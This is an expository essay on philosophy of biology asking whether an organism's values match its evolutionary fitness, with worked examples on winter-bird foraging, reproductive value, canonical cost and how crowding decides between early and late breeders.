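# Whether an organism's values can be identified with its evolutionary fitness, and what its behaviour reveals about them

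## What it means to identify values with fitness

Animals treat some outcomes as better than others. They approach food and mates, avoid cold and injury, and will give up a little of one good thing to get more of another. Natural selection shaped these preferences because individuals that ranked outcomes in certain ways left more descendants than others did, and the descendants inherited the ranking. Biologists measure this reproductive success as fitness. Since selection built the organism's own scale of better and worse, we can ask whether that scale is fitness itself, or a copy of it that guides behaviour, and whether an observer could infer the scale from what the organism does.

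People can like something because liking it helped their ancestors reproduce, even if reproduction is not what they care about. The taste for sugar is an example. On the usual evolutionary account, sweetness once went with ripe fruit and other energy-rich foods, so people who sought it out ate better and raised more children. But a child who reaches for a biscuit wants the sweet taste, and she will like it just as well in a drink whose sweetener has no calories.

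Biologists distinguish ultimate, or evolutionary, explanations of why a trait spread from proximate explanations of the mechanism that produces the behaviour in this animal now. Proximate explanations of behaviour are often psychological. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat the eggs that other workers lay. Saying that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead is a harmless metaphor for the behaviour's function when meant as an evolutionary explanation, but it is false as a psychological one, because a bee's nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid for such wants. In Okasha's view, she is obeying hormonal impulses.

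### Fitness, utility and as-if goals

Fitness measures how successfully a type, meaning a genotype or trait that several individuals can share, leaves descendants. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (Abrams, 2012) distinguishes this type fitness from token fitness, which belongs to a particular individual. If fitness were the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the statement that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition and explain nothing. For this reason, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry. A healthy animal can have a strong disposition to reproduce and still die in a landslide before it does. The propensity is hard to quantify because the right measure depends on the population model, and alternative measures can rank the same types differently.

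Reproductive value is the expected contribution to future generations of an individual in a given state or at a given age. Biologists can attach it to actions as well. In *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017), an organism does not know which of several states of nature it faces. It believes with probability pᵢ that state i is the true one, and an action u has reproductive value Vᵢ(u) if that state holds. The expected reproductive value of the action is then

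V(u) = p₁V₁(u) + p₂V₂(u) + … + pₙVₙ(u).

The formula matches the one economists use for an action's expected utility, with reproductive values in place of utilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise their expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms. The theorem does not require the agent to have a list of utilities or do arithmetic, only to have a consistent policy, a rule stating what it does in each state. An as-if goal is a quantity that behaviour would maximise if the organism were pursuing it, whether or not anything in the organism represents that quantity.

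### Three claims under one name

Someone who identifies an organism's values with its fitness may be making any of three claims. The behavioural claim is that the organism chooses as a fitness maximiser would. The numerical claim is that some quantity inside the organism matches fitness numerically. The representational claim is that some inner state is about fitness, as a fuel gauge is about fuel.

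An animal can easily behave as if it plans without planning. Spiders of the genus *Portia* make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments that Okasha describes found no planning, although the spiders appear to scan the ground and plan the route before setting out. The spider steers at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this rule of thumb happens to produce the direct route.

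An inner state could correlate with fitness without being about it. Freshwater plankton, for example, move up and down in the water over the course of the day. They respond mainly to light intensity, but selection probably favoured the movement because it helped them escape predators. If some inner state guides the movement, it tracks light. In a natural lake that state may rise and fall quite reliably with the animal's prospects, but an experimenter with a lamp can break the correlation. A state can also be about fitness without matching it, as when a person thinks hard about how many descendants he will leave and gets the number badly wrong. In the plainest case, according to Okasha, a system that represents a goal has an inner state that stands for the goal, compares it with the actual state, and alters the actual state to fit. None of this has to be conscious.

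The behavioural claim also assumes what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal. An ant that carries the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, which allows the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves its own reproduction but its climbing serves the fluke's, so its behaviours do not all maximise the same organism's fitness. Okasha thinks such cases are exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress most of their internal conflicts.

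*Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) draws a looser comparison. It pairs fitness landscapes, which plot fitness against possible combinations of features, with "utility landscapes" in individual minds, and matches the peaks of one to the peaks of the other. This parallel does not establish any of the three claims, because two searches can have the same form and maximize different quantities.

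### Campbell's vicarious selectors

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues for identifying values with fitness, starting from the difference between a living thing and a river. A thirsty animal looks for water, whereas a river does nothing to stop itself from drying up. An organism must keep producing its own components or die, so some conditions help it and others threaten it. Heylighen takes this difference to be the origin of good and bad. He finds a primitive form of the distinction in the membrane of a single cell, which lets food in and keeps toxins out.

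Natural selection could simply kill every organism that makes a wrong move, but organisms do better if they have a mechanism that rejects such moves beforehand. Donald T. Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called these mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poisoning that might otherwise have killed it. Heylighen concludes that one can understand an organism's instinctive value system as "its internal representation of the fitness demands imposed by natural selection".

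He accepts that the selectors make mistakes, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that happens to be poisonous. But selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically, and over time it has added finer selectors to the crude ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn. A more recent selector, which responds to the sight of the bush and the expectation of pain, keeps the animal from entering it.

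This is a good argument for a rough behavioural match, at least in environments like those where the selectors evolved. It gives weaker support to the representational claim. Taste responds to bitterness, and pain signals likely damage, so each selector stands for something that mattered to fitness, but no state in Heylighen's account stands for fitness as a whole. He rejects the numerical claim outright. In his view, the selectors act locally, on different aspects of a problem and over different spans of time, and never add up to a one-dimensional utility function. When they conflict, the brain resolves the conflict through something like a discussion among them.

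That denial concerns only mechanism. An animal that is both hungry and frightened must eat or run. If its selectors settle such conflicts consistently, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem a utility function describes its choices, even though nothing in the animal computes that function. Otherwise, no utility function describes the animal, and it does not choose as a fitness maximiser would either.

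### Van Hateren's internal estimate

J. H. van Hateren holds the view that Heylighen rejects. He proposes that organisms estimate their own fitness as a single number. By fitness he means an expected rate of reproduction, which changes from moment to moment as food runs short or health improves. In *A theory of consciousness* (2018), he writes it as f = Fw, where w is the relevant part of the world, including the organism itself, and F is the whole process by which w determines that rate. No organism can observe f, so it forms an estimate, x = Xu, using only its sensory input, u. The estimator X has many components, some concerned with catching prey, others with thirst or pain.

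The estimate controls how much the organism changes at random. An organism that meets a new problem with no inherited or learned response cannot know which way to change, but it can know roughly how much. Its variability should fall as its estimated fitness rises. When its prospects are poor, staying the same probably means death, while large random changes offer some chance of improvement, although many will make matters worse. The organism then drifts quickly away from forms with low estimates and stays longer near forms with high ones.

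Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, tested this in simulated populations. In one simulation, the mutation rate depended on a property that had no bearing on fitness. One in four hereditary types mutated slowly and the rest mutated fast. The population became concentrated in the slow types, as though it were aiming at them. In another set of simulations, the mutation rate fell as an organism's estimate of its own fitness rose. Van Hateren ran 100 contests between these populations and ones with a fixed mutation rate, and the fixed-rate populations gradually died out.

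In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, van Hateren (2015) concludes that ordinary Darwinian evolution produces only as-if goals, but that an organism with an internal estimate has a high value of that estimate as a genuine goal. The mechanism would work with any quantity, as the slow-mutating types show, but only fitness would last as a goal under selection, so the estimate must represent fitness. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) defends the word "represent" on the ground that the estimate acts on the organism through random variation, which makes its link to the outside world indirect.

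The simulations show that such a mechanism could evolve, but not that animals have one. There was no limit on how accurately the simulated organisms could estimate their fitness. Van Hateren reports similar results when the estimates are somewhat inaccurate, and he expects real organisms to depend on rules of thumb, since an exact estimate would require simulating the organism, its rivals and its surroundings. His direct evidence is that cells under stress raise their mutation rates. For brains, his only evidence is the large regions that deal with value and reward, parts of which may regulate variability. Heylighen's many separate selectors would explain those regions just as well. Van Hateren also expects the estimate to be spread through the organism's physiology rather than held in any one variable, which makes it hard to say what measurement would count against the theory.

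Even if the theory is right, it constrains an organism's values only loosely. The estimate governs only responses whose consequences the organism cannot foresee. Inherited and learned mechanisms, presumably including a liking for sugar, govern the rest. Selection also acts on the parts of the estimate only through the accuracy of the whole, so hunger could overstate the worth of food as long as another component compensated. Nor can selection fix the size of the overall estimate, only the combination of the estimate and the organism's response to it. If the estimate were twice as large in every situation and the response to it correspondingly weaker, the organism would behave exactly as before, and selection could not favour either version.

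### Units and zeros

Whether an internal number could match a fitness number depends on which features of each, such as ratios, are meaningful. Calling 30 degrees Fahrenheit twice as hot as 15 makes no sense, because the same temperatures in Celsius are about −1 and −9. In *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman apply this sort of test to fitness by asking which changes to the fitness numbers would leave an evolutionary model's predictions unchanged.

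The unit and zero of a utility scale are arbitrary, because an agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices if all its utilities are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Suppose an animal must choose between two nest sites. The first has a reproductive value, V, of 0.8 in a dry spring and 0.2 in a wet one, with dry and wet equally likely, and the second has 0.48 either way. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.48, so an animal that maximises expected V takes the risky site. An animal that scores outcomes as 10V − 3 has expected scores of 2 and 1.8 and takes it as well. It gives the risky site a score of −1 in a wet spring, while every outcome is positive on the original scale, but no choice between the sites would reveal the difference. An animal that scores outcomes by the square root of V still ranks them in the same order, but its expected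 scores are about 0.67 and 0.69, so it takes the safe site. When there is risk, an animal can therefore rank outcomes by reproductive value and still not choose the option with the highest expected reproductive value.

Fitness behaves differently, and how it behaves depends on the model. Take generations that do not overlap. If a type makes up a share p of the population and its members leave w offspring on average, its share in the next generation is

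p′ = p · w / (mean w).

With two equally common types that leave 2 offspring and 1, the better type goes from one half to two thirds. Multiply both numbers by ten and the answer is still two thirds, because the ten cancels. Add ten to both and the share rises only to about 0.52. Where births and deaths go on continuously, biologists use a growth rate m in place of w, and the share changes according to

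dp/dt = p(m − mean m).

Here a constant added to every m cancels. If every m is multiplied by a positive constant, the population follows the same path at a different speed.

The two models are closely related. A growth rate is the logarithm of a growth factor, so multiplying w by a number adds a constant to m. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* uses the logarithmic scale because it makes the strength of selection a simple difference between two types. But taking a logarithm does more than change the unit and zero point, so an organism that maximised the expected value of w would accept some gambles that an organism maximising the expected value of m would refuse. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) discusses an experiment whose interpretation changes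 with the definition of fitness. Anyone who makes the numerical claim has to state which fitness the internal numbers are supposed to match.

Huttegger and colleagues show that treating the zero of w as arbitrary, like the zero of utility, can reverse the predicted direction of evolution. In their example, each of two types scores 1 on meeting its own kind and 0 otherwise, so the more common type takes over. They divide the rate of change by mean fitness, as the model with separate generations in effect does. Mean fitness in this game never exceeds 1, so subtracting 1.25 from every score makes the mean negative everywhere, and the rarer type gains instead. The ranking of payoffs without their magnitudes is not enough to predict the outcome either. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.25, an even mixture of the three strategies is unstable. If a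 draw scores −0.25 instead, the payoffs keep the same order, but the population settles on the even mixture.

Fitness also differs from utility when two populations interact, because its scale affects how fast each population evolves relative to the other. In ordinary game theory, rescaling each player's utilities separately leaves the equilibria unchanged. But when Huttegger and colleagues multiplied the fitnesses of only one of two interacting populations by 0.1, that population evolved more slowly relative to the other, and some starting points led to a different outcome.

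### Where good turns into bad

Organisms seem to sort outcomes into good and bad as well as into better and worse. Felt pleasantness, or valence, has a sign as well as a size. To match such a scale, fitness would need a point where good turns into bad, and relative fitness has none. Suppose two types in one population have growth rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a year, and two types in another have rates of −0.1 and −0.3. The gap is 0.2 in both, so from the same starting shares the composition changes in exactly the same way, even though both types are multiplying in the first population and dying out in the second.

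Neither w = 0 nor the population's mean fitness works as the neutral point between good and bad states. At w = 0 an organism has no offspring at all, so any outcome that leaves some chance of reproducing would count as good. The mean is more plausible, since types above it spread and types below it shrink, but it depends on how well competitors are doing. A well-fed animal would be in a bad state merely because its rivals were doing better, and a type that had taken over the whole population would always be exactly neutral, whether food was plentiful or scarce.

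Absolute growth looks more promising. When individuals on average just replace themselves, w is 1 and m is 0. The population grows above that level and declines below it. Van Hateren argues that behavioural variability should be low above replacement and high below it. If he is right, organisms have a practical use for something like a zero, although the curve he uses to represent this relation falls smoothly, with no break at replacement.

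The replacement level remains an awkward zero for values. A meal or a wound has no growth rate of its own. It raises or lowers reproductive value relative to an alternative, so whether it counts as a gain depends on which alternative one has in mind. Populations also stop growing when they reach the limit of their food supply. Average growth is then zero, so the replacement level coincides with the population mean and has the same faults. Treating growth as good also needs an argument. Van Hateren points out that treating survival as a built-in goal of life tacitly assumes that existing is better than not existing, and he finds no support for that judgement in the basic Darwinian scheme.

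Heylighen's account suggests looking at changes instead of levels. A swimming bacterium that senses less food or more poison than a moment ago changes direction until things improve. Whether a change is an improvement does not depend on where the scale has its zero. Fitness could therefore define "improving" and "worsening", but not "good" and "bad", since a starving animal that finds a crumb is better off than before but still starving.

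## A winter bird choosing between food and safety

A small bird in winter spends the short day eating to build up the fat it needs to survive the long night. Feeding often takes it away from cover and into places where hawks hunt. An hour in the open might bring it a few seeds and a small chance of death, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction, have to find one before they can say how a well-adapted bird would behave.

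In 1986, the mathematician John McNamara and the biologist Alasdair Houston proposed reproductive value as a common currency for the different effects of an action. Energy gained, an injury and a risk of death each change the number of offspring an animal can expect, so an observer can compare them by the size of the change. This way of joining survival to feeding transformed behavioural ecology in the 1980s, according to *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics*. The theory is also the strongest case for a match between values and fitness, because it assigns a fitness number to every situation the animal can be in and every action it can take.

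### Reproductive value in each state

McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, describe an animal by its state, x. The state may include its energy reserves and body temperature, and also things outside it, such as the number of young in its nest. In the simplest setting, the reproductive value V(x, t) is the number of surviving offspring that an animal in state x at time t can expect to produce from then on. An action u may yield some offspring at once, B(x, t; u) on average. It also changes the state in which the animal starts the next period. Its total worth is

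H(x, t; u) = B(x, t; u) + E[V(X′, t + 1)],

where X′ is the state one period later and E means the average over chance events. A dead animal has a reproductive value of 0. The best action is the one with the highest H, and V(x, t) equals that highest H.

Most of what an animal does produces no offspring, so B is zero and the action's value comes entirely from how it changes the animal's state. Houston and McNamara (1988), in *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour*, used this to compare eating with drinking, or eating with hiding from predators. They also modelled a bird that divides its day between singing for a mate and other activities, and looked for conditions that would produce a burst of song at dawn. They count an animal's information about its surroundings as part of its state, so exploring can have value even when the animal finds no food.

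McNamara and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a vole under cover that could come out for a food item containing e units of energy. The vole uses up one unit whatever it does, and if it comes out, a predator kills it with probability z. It should come out if

V(x + e − 1, t + 1) − V(x − 1, t + 1) > z · V(x + e − 1, t + 1).

The left side is what the food adds to the vole's expected offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the expected offspring the vole would lose by dying. In many settings, each extra unit of reserves adds less than the one before. A fat vole then gains the least from food and would lose the most by dying, so the vole should come out only when its reserves are below some critical level. That level is lower when the open ground is more dangerous.

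Using the inequality requires V at the next moment, which depends on what the vole will do afterwards. In dynamic programming, the modeller therefore assigns a value to each state at a final time and works backwards one period at a time. Biologists call these final values the terminal reward.

### Working back from dusk

Suppose a bird survives the night if it has at least two units of reserves at dusk, and starves otherwise. Survival is worth 1 and starvation is worth 0. In each hour of daylight, the bird searches for food either in cover or in the open. In cover, it finds a unit of food with probability 0.6 and faces no danger. In the open, a hawk kills it with probability 0.2, and if it survives, it finds a unit with probability 0.9. An hour in the open therefore leaves it alive with a new unit with probability 0.72, alive with nothing new with probability 0.08, and dead with probability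 0.2. The bird is assumed to burn no reserves before dusk, which keeps the arithmetic short.

In the last hour, a bird with one unit lives only if it finds another. Its chance of surviving is 0.60 in cover and 0.72 in the open, so it should go into the open. A bird with two units should stay in cover, and a bird with none will die whatever it does.

An hour earlier, a bird with one unit that searches in cover has a 0.6 chance of starting the last hour with two units, which is worth 1. Otherwise it starts the last hour with one unit, which is worth 0.72. The two options come to

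cover: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.888

open: 0.72 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.72 = 0.778.

Taking cover is now the better choice, because the bird will have another chance to feed. The table gives the value of each state, with the better choice and the value of the other choice in brackets.

| Reserves | Two hours left | One hour left | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.518 (open; cover 0.432) | 0 (no difference) | 0 |
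| 1 unit | 0.888 (cover; open 0.778) | 0.72 (open; cover 0.60) | 0 |
| 2 units | 1 (cover; open 0.80) | 1 (cover; open 0.80) | 1 |

The value of food depends on the bird's reserves and the time. To a bird that has one unit, a second is worth 0.112 with two hours left, 0.28 with one hour left and 1 at dusk. To get that unit at once and for certain, the bird should accept a risk of death of up to 11.2 per cent with two hours left, up to 28 per cent with one hour left, and any risk short of certain death at dusk. A third unit is worth nothing at any time.

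The same method can measure the harm of an injury. Suppose a wound confines the bird to cover until morning and halves its chance of finding food there, to 0.3. In the last hour, the wound lowers the reproductive value of a bird with one unit from 0.72 to 0.30. It doesn't lower the reproductive value of a bird with two units, provided that the wound heals overnight.

These choices rule out one simple internal scale. A bird that took a fixed pleasure in each unit of food, had a fixed fear of hawks and considered only the present hour would make the same choice whatever its reserves or the time of day. If feelings guide the bird from hour to hour, its hunger or its fear must change with both.

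### More dangers and longer winters

Many animals can adjust their behaviour by small degrees, for example by looking up more often while they feed. The comparison is then between rates. If a way of foraging brings in energy at rate γ and exposes the animal to death at rate M, the best way makes

γ · ∂V/∂x − M · V

as large as possible, as McNamara and colleagues explain. The first term is the rate at which feeding raises reproductive value, since ∂V/∂x is the value of a little more energy. The second is the rate at which predation lowers it. Other effects add further terms. If foraging also wears the animal's body down, one subtracts the rate of wear multiplied by what a unit of wear costs in reproductive value.

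Biologists have mostly studied such trade-offs in pairs, usually energy against survival. In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara bring these pairs into one framework, with reproductive value as the common currency. Comparing the problems shows which of them share a logical structure and where a model is missing. They supply one of the missing models, in which an animal forages under a risk of predation while damage accumulates in its body.

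A fuller model must also say what surviving the night is worth, which depends on the rest of the winter and on the breeding season. McNamara and colleagues considered a winter made up of many identical periods, ending in a spring when a bird's reserves affect its breeding. With k periods left, and k large, the reproductive value of a bird that behaves optimally is approximately

V(x) ≈ K · λᵏ · v(x).

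Here λ is the share of birds that survive from one period to the next once their reserves have settled into a steady pattern, and v(x) is the worth of reserves x relative to full reserves. The terminal reward affects only the constant K, which multiplies the worth of every option equally and so doesn't change which option is best.

This limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. Suppose two populations of birds have the same winter but different springs. In one, fat birds breed far better than thin ones, and in the other all survivors breed equally well. For most of the winter, optimal birds in both populations would forage in much the same way. McNamara and colleagues report that a small bird's reserves usually take about two weeks to settle into the steady pattern, so someone watching the birds in December could hardly tell what fat would be worth to them in April.

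### Canonical cost and its rivals

McNamara and Houston gave the name canonical cost to the fitness an animal loses by taking an action that is not the best one:

c(x, t; u) = V(x, t) − H(x, t; u).

The best action has a canonical cost of zero. For a bird with one unit in the last hour, staying in cover has a canonical cost of 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. An hour earlier, the canonical cost of going into the open is 0.110.

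Canonical costs add up over time. A bird that always searches in the open, starting with one unit and two hours left, survives the night with probability 0.634, which is 0.254 lower than the 0.888 for a bird that chooses well. Of this difference, 0.110 comes from going out in the first hour. The other 0.144 comes from going out again in the last hour when it already has two units. That mistake has a canonical cost of 0.2, and the bird is in a position to make it with probability 0.72. An animal that minimised its expected total canonical cost would therefore maximise its reproductive value.

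Houston and McNamara also use these losses in fitness to judge how far to trust a model's conclusions. If a mistake barely reduces fitness, selection against it is weak and real animals may well make it. An animal's preferences should therefore match fitness most closely where a wrong choice would reduce it most, and they could match it quite loosely elsewhere.

McNamara and Houston's 1986 analysis also shows that many other cost functions explain the same behaviour, which weakens the case for a match. Suppose the bird counts death by hawk as a loss of 0.3, on top of missing the 1 it would have had for surviving the night. Each hour in the open then lowers its expected score by a further 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With one unit in the last hour, the open scores 0.66 and cover 0.60. With one unit an hour earlier, cover scores 0.864 and the open 0.713. With no reserves and two hours left, the open still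 scores slightly higher, at 0.415 to 0.396. With two units, cover scores higher at both times. The bird makes the same choices as one that cares only about living through the night.

This bird's values differ from fitness by more than a change of unit or zero, because fitness treats death by hawk and death by starvation as equally bad, while the bird treats death by hawk as worse. A bird that counted death by hawk as 0.3 better than starvation would also choose the open with one unit in the last hour, by 0.78 to 0.60, and cover an hour earlier, by 0.912 to 0.842. Its other choices in the table would also stay the same. The two birds behave differently only when they have no reserves in the last hour, when the one that dreads hawks stays in cover and the one that prefers them to starving goes out. Selection cannot favour either, since both die before morning.

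Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it fixes an agent's utilities (apart from their unit and zero) only for someone who knows the agent's preferences among all possible gambles, and the bird has just two to choose from in any hour. More varied gambles would distinguish the candidates. With one unit in the last hour, a bird that maximises its chance of surviving the night should go into the open as long as the risk from hawks is below one in three. The bird with the extra dread stops doing so at one in four. If the risk were 30 per cent, the first bird would go out, because its chance of surviving the night would be 0.63 rather than 0.60, and the second would stay in. Selection could also act on this difference, but only if the birds' ancestors had often met afternoons of that kind.

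A quite different internal scale would also produce optimal behaviour. A bird could feel a pang equal to the canonical cost whenever it began a suboptimal action, and act only to avoid pangs. It would choose correctly in every state without looking ahead or caring what happens at dusk. General theorems describe how many reward functions fit a given policy, but these examples are enough to show that optimal behaviour does not establish the numerical claim.

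The problem also arises with real animals. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms' choices are consistent with maximising some utility. The choices make several candidates for that utility unlikely, including the total amount of food eaten, but do not show what it is.

### Cost functions and goal functions

In *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), David McFarland and Houston distinguished an animal's cost function from its goal function. The cost function describes the actual risks and losses that the environment imposes on the animal, such as the chance of starving at a given level of reserves. The goal function is what the animal's own decision-making follows. The winter bird shows that the two can differ even in a perfectly adapted animal, since the bird with an extra dread of hawks has a goal function that differs from its cost function and loses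 nothing by it.

The goal function may not even include the things that matter in the cost function. A bird would make every choice in the table if it searched in the open only when the number of units it still needed equalled the number of hours left. It could follow this rule by sensing how fat it is and how much the light has faded. The rule doesn't involve hawks, probabilities or survival. It works because of the particular level of danger in the open. If hawks killed 40 per cent of the birds that searched there, a bird with one unit still to find in the last hour would have a 0.54 chance of surviving in the open and a 0.60 chance in cover, but a bird following the rule would still search in the open.

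McNamara and colleagues expect real animals to use such simple rules, which work well in natural conditions but can fail in artificial ones. For instance, many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg available. This is probably useful in the wild, but under artificial conditions birds will try to sit on objects too large to be eggs.

Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, describes an organism whose goal function could be simpler still. *Stentor* is a single-celled animal that fixes itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth with hair-like cilia. When a noxious substance reaches it, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract, or let go of the rock. This list runs from the cheapest response to the most expensive in energy, and *Stentor* generally works through it in that order, though it sometimes skips a step. In a model that Wahde takes from the psychologist John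 Staddon, each response has its own number, U, which changes according to

dU/dt = bX − aU.

X is the concentration of the irritant, and a and b are constants that differ between responses. U rises with exposure and fades afterwards, except for feeding, where it stays fixed. The animal does whatever has the highest U. Wahde calls these values utilities, and an animal that acts on the highest one is rational in his sense. But they depend on recent exposure to an irritant. The equation has no term for reproductive value, although selection presumably set the constants.

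The biologists' common currency is different from a common currency inside the animal. Spurrett quotes McNamara and Houston's argument beside a psychological argument that the brain must represent competing goods on a single dimension, and notes that readers might take them for versions of the same argument. McNamara and Houston's premise is that anyone who wants to understand behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to compare costs and benefits on one scale. It is the biologist who needs that scale. The psychological view requires far more of the animal. As *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines it, the animal must represent how much better one option is than another, which the bird that counts units and hours does not do. Evidence for such a representation has to come from experiments on choice and on the brain.

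### Testing the predictions

Economists can infer a utility function from an agent's choices without saying what the agent wants. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* explains that behavioural ecologists instead start with hypotheses about the environment, the available actions and how each action affects fitness. Their predictions can therefore be wrong, so a successful prediction carries some weight.

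McNamara and colleagues think that simple optimality models often predict behaviour reasonably well in the environment where it evolved. Winter fat in birds shows both a strength of this method and a difficulty with it. If a bird's risks did not depend on its reserves, the best strategy for long-term survival would sometimes have it carry as much fat as it could. Real birds carry less than that. McNamara and colleagues infer that fat makes predation more likely, and there are good physical reasons to agree, because a heavy bird is slower to escape and uses more energy in flight, so it must spend longer feeding in danger. But the inference assumes that the birds behave optimally, so it cannot also be evidence that they do.

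The models also give reason not to judge what matters to an animal by what kills it. In most of them, far fewer birds starve than are killed by predators, because selection balances the effects of small changes in behaviour, not the total deaths from each cause. A bird that almost never starves may still arrange its whole day around the risk of starving. Improving a food source can even increase starvation. If a safe but poor source improves slightly, birds spend more time there and less at a rich but dangerous one. Predators kill fewer of them, but their average intake falls and more starve.

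The clearest failure concerns gambling with food. Suppose two food sources bring in the same average amount, γ, per unit of time, but one is steadier than the other. A bird with reserves x and time s left before dusk needs more than x* to survive the night. It should choose the steadier source if

x + γs > x*

and the more variable one otherwise. In other words, a bird that expects to have enough should play safe, and a bird that expects to fall short should gamble, since only a lucky run can save it. Being able to switch between the sources during the day helps a good deal. A bird that starts out expecting to reach exactly x* has an even chance of surviving if it must keep to one source. If it can switch, and the standard deviation of the variable source is three times that of the steady one, its chance is three in four.

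McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not support the prediction that hungry animals gamble. They suggest that the animal may not see the experiment as the experimenter does. In the laboratory the two options stay the same throughout, the weather never turns bad and no predator attacks, but the animal cannot know this. Its behaviour evolved in a more complex world, and they see explaining laboratory behaviour as a by-product of what works in that world as a challenge for the theory. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, apply the same reasoning to bad decisions in general. Selection acts on how well a rule promotes reproductive success, so a bad decision may be a side effect of a good rule.

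The defence is plausible, and the behavioural claim could still be true in the wild. But the defence also makes it harder to learn what the animal values. A bird that maximises its survival and one with an extra dread of hawks would behave differently only on afternoons when the danger differs from what their ancestors usually met. An experimenter could arrange such an afternoon, but if the bird stayed in cover, she could not tell whether it dreaded hawks more than fitness warrants or had not learned how dangerous the open was.

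## Early and late breeders in growing and crowded populations

In calculating the winter bird's reproductive value, we counted an offspring born next year as equal to one born this year. In a growing population, the offspring born this year adds more to fitness because it can start breeding sooner. The size of this advantage depends on what eventually stops the population from growing, so which of two types is fitter can depend on the kind of crowding.

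In an imaginary species, counting only females, a type A female has two daughters at age 1 and dies, while a type B female has three daughters at age 2 and dies. Daughters belong to their mother's type. One way to compare the types is by lifetime reproduction, R0, the expected number of offspring over a whole life, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. Another is by growth rate, r, the natural logarithm of the factor λ by which a type multiplies each year. A doubles every year, so its λ is 2 and its r is 0.69. B triples every two years, so its λ is √3, or about 1.73, and its r is 0.55.

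With unlimited food and space, type A multiplies faster than type B. If a habitat starts with one newborn of each type, ten years later it has 1,024 newborns of type A and 243 of type B.

### Which ages crowding kills

No population grows forever. To find out which type wins in a crowded habitat, biologists imagine that one type has filled it and that crowding holds its numbers steady. They then imagine adding a few individuals of the other type, too few to affect the crowding, and ask whether these would multiply. The long-run growth rate of the newcomers while they are rare is called their invasion fitness.

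Suppose first that crowding kills only newborns. A share s of them survive, and the survivors face no further danger before they breed. A population of A is steady when 2s = 1, so s is 1/2. A rare female of type B then leaves an average of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 surviving daughters every two years, so her type multiplies by about 1.22 a year and spreads. A population of B is steady when 3s = 1, so s is 1/3. A rare female of type A then leaves an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 of a surviving daughter, so her type dies out. The type with the higher R0 wins because newborn deaths reduce both types' lifetime reproduction by the same proportion.

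Now suppose that crowding lowers survival equally in every year of life, to q. A daughter of type A must survive one year before she breeds, and a daughter of type B must survive two. A population of A is steady when 2q = 1, so q is 1/2. A rare female of type B then leaves 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75 daughters who live to breed, and her type dies out. A population of B is steady when 3q² = 1, so q is about 0.58. A rare female of type A then leaves 2q, or about 1.15, so this time A wins. Crowding multiplies both types' yearly growth factors by the same q, so the type with the higher r keeps its advantage however crowded the habitat becomes.

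Whether A or B spreads faster can also change as a habitat fills up. If crowding kills only newborns, and a fraction s of them survive, A multiplies by 2s each year and B by √(3s). These factors are equal when s is 3/4, so A spreads faster while the habitat is fairly empty, and B spreads faster once more than a quarter of newborns die.

Textbooks often state that evolution maximises R0 and also that crowding keeps R0 equal to 1. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, trace this apparent contradiction to a notation that leaves out the environment. They write fitness as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E, where E includes the density of other animals. B's R0 is 3 in an empty habitat and 1 in a habitat full of B. In any constant environment, r is positive exactly when R0 is above 1, so either measure shows whether a rare type can invade.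 But a biologist who ranks types by either measure in an uncrowded laboratory can wrongly predict which will win in the field.

### When evolution maximises a quantity

Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, considered steady populations made up of a single type. They gave three conditions under which the type that no other can displace maximises a fairly simple function. Which function it is depends on how density acts.

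Metz and colleagues show how much can turn on this with a model of the age at maturity. Juveniles die at rate μJ and mature at age T. Adults die at rate μA and have daughters at rate b. Animals that mature later are more fertile, with b = T − 1 in an uncrowded habitat. Lifetime reproduction is

R0 = b · e^(−μJ·T) / μA.

They consider six ways crowding might act. The table gives the best age at maturity for each when the uncrowded death rates are 0.25 for juveniles and 0.5 for adults.

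| What crowding changes | What the winning type maximises | Best T (uncrowded) |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile and adult death rates, by the same amount | r in an uncrowded habitat | 3.6 |
| The adult death rate, or the birth rate, or the age at maturity by a fixed delay | R0 in an uncrowded habitat | 5.0 |
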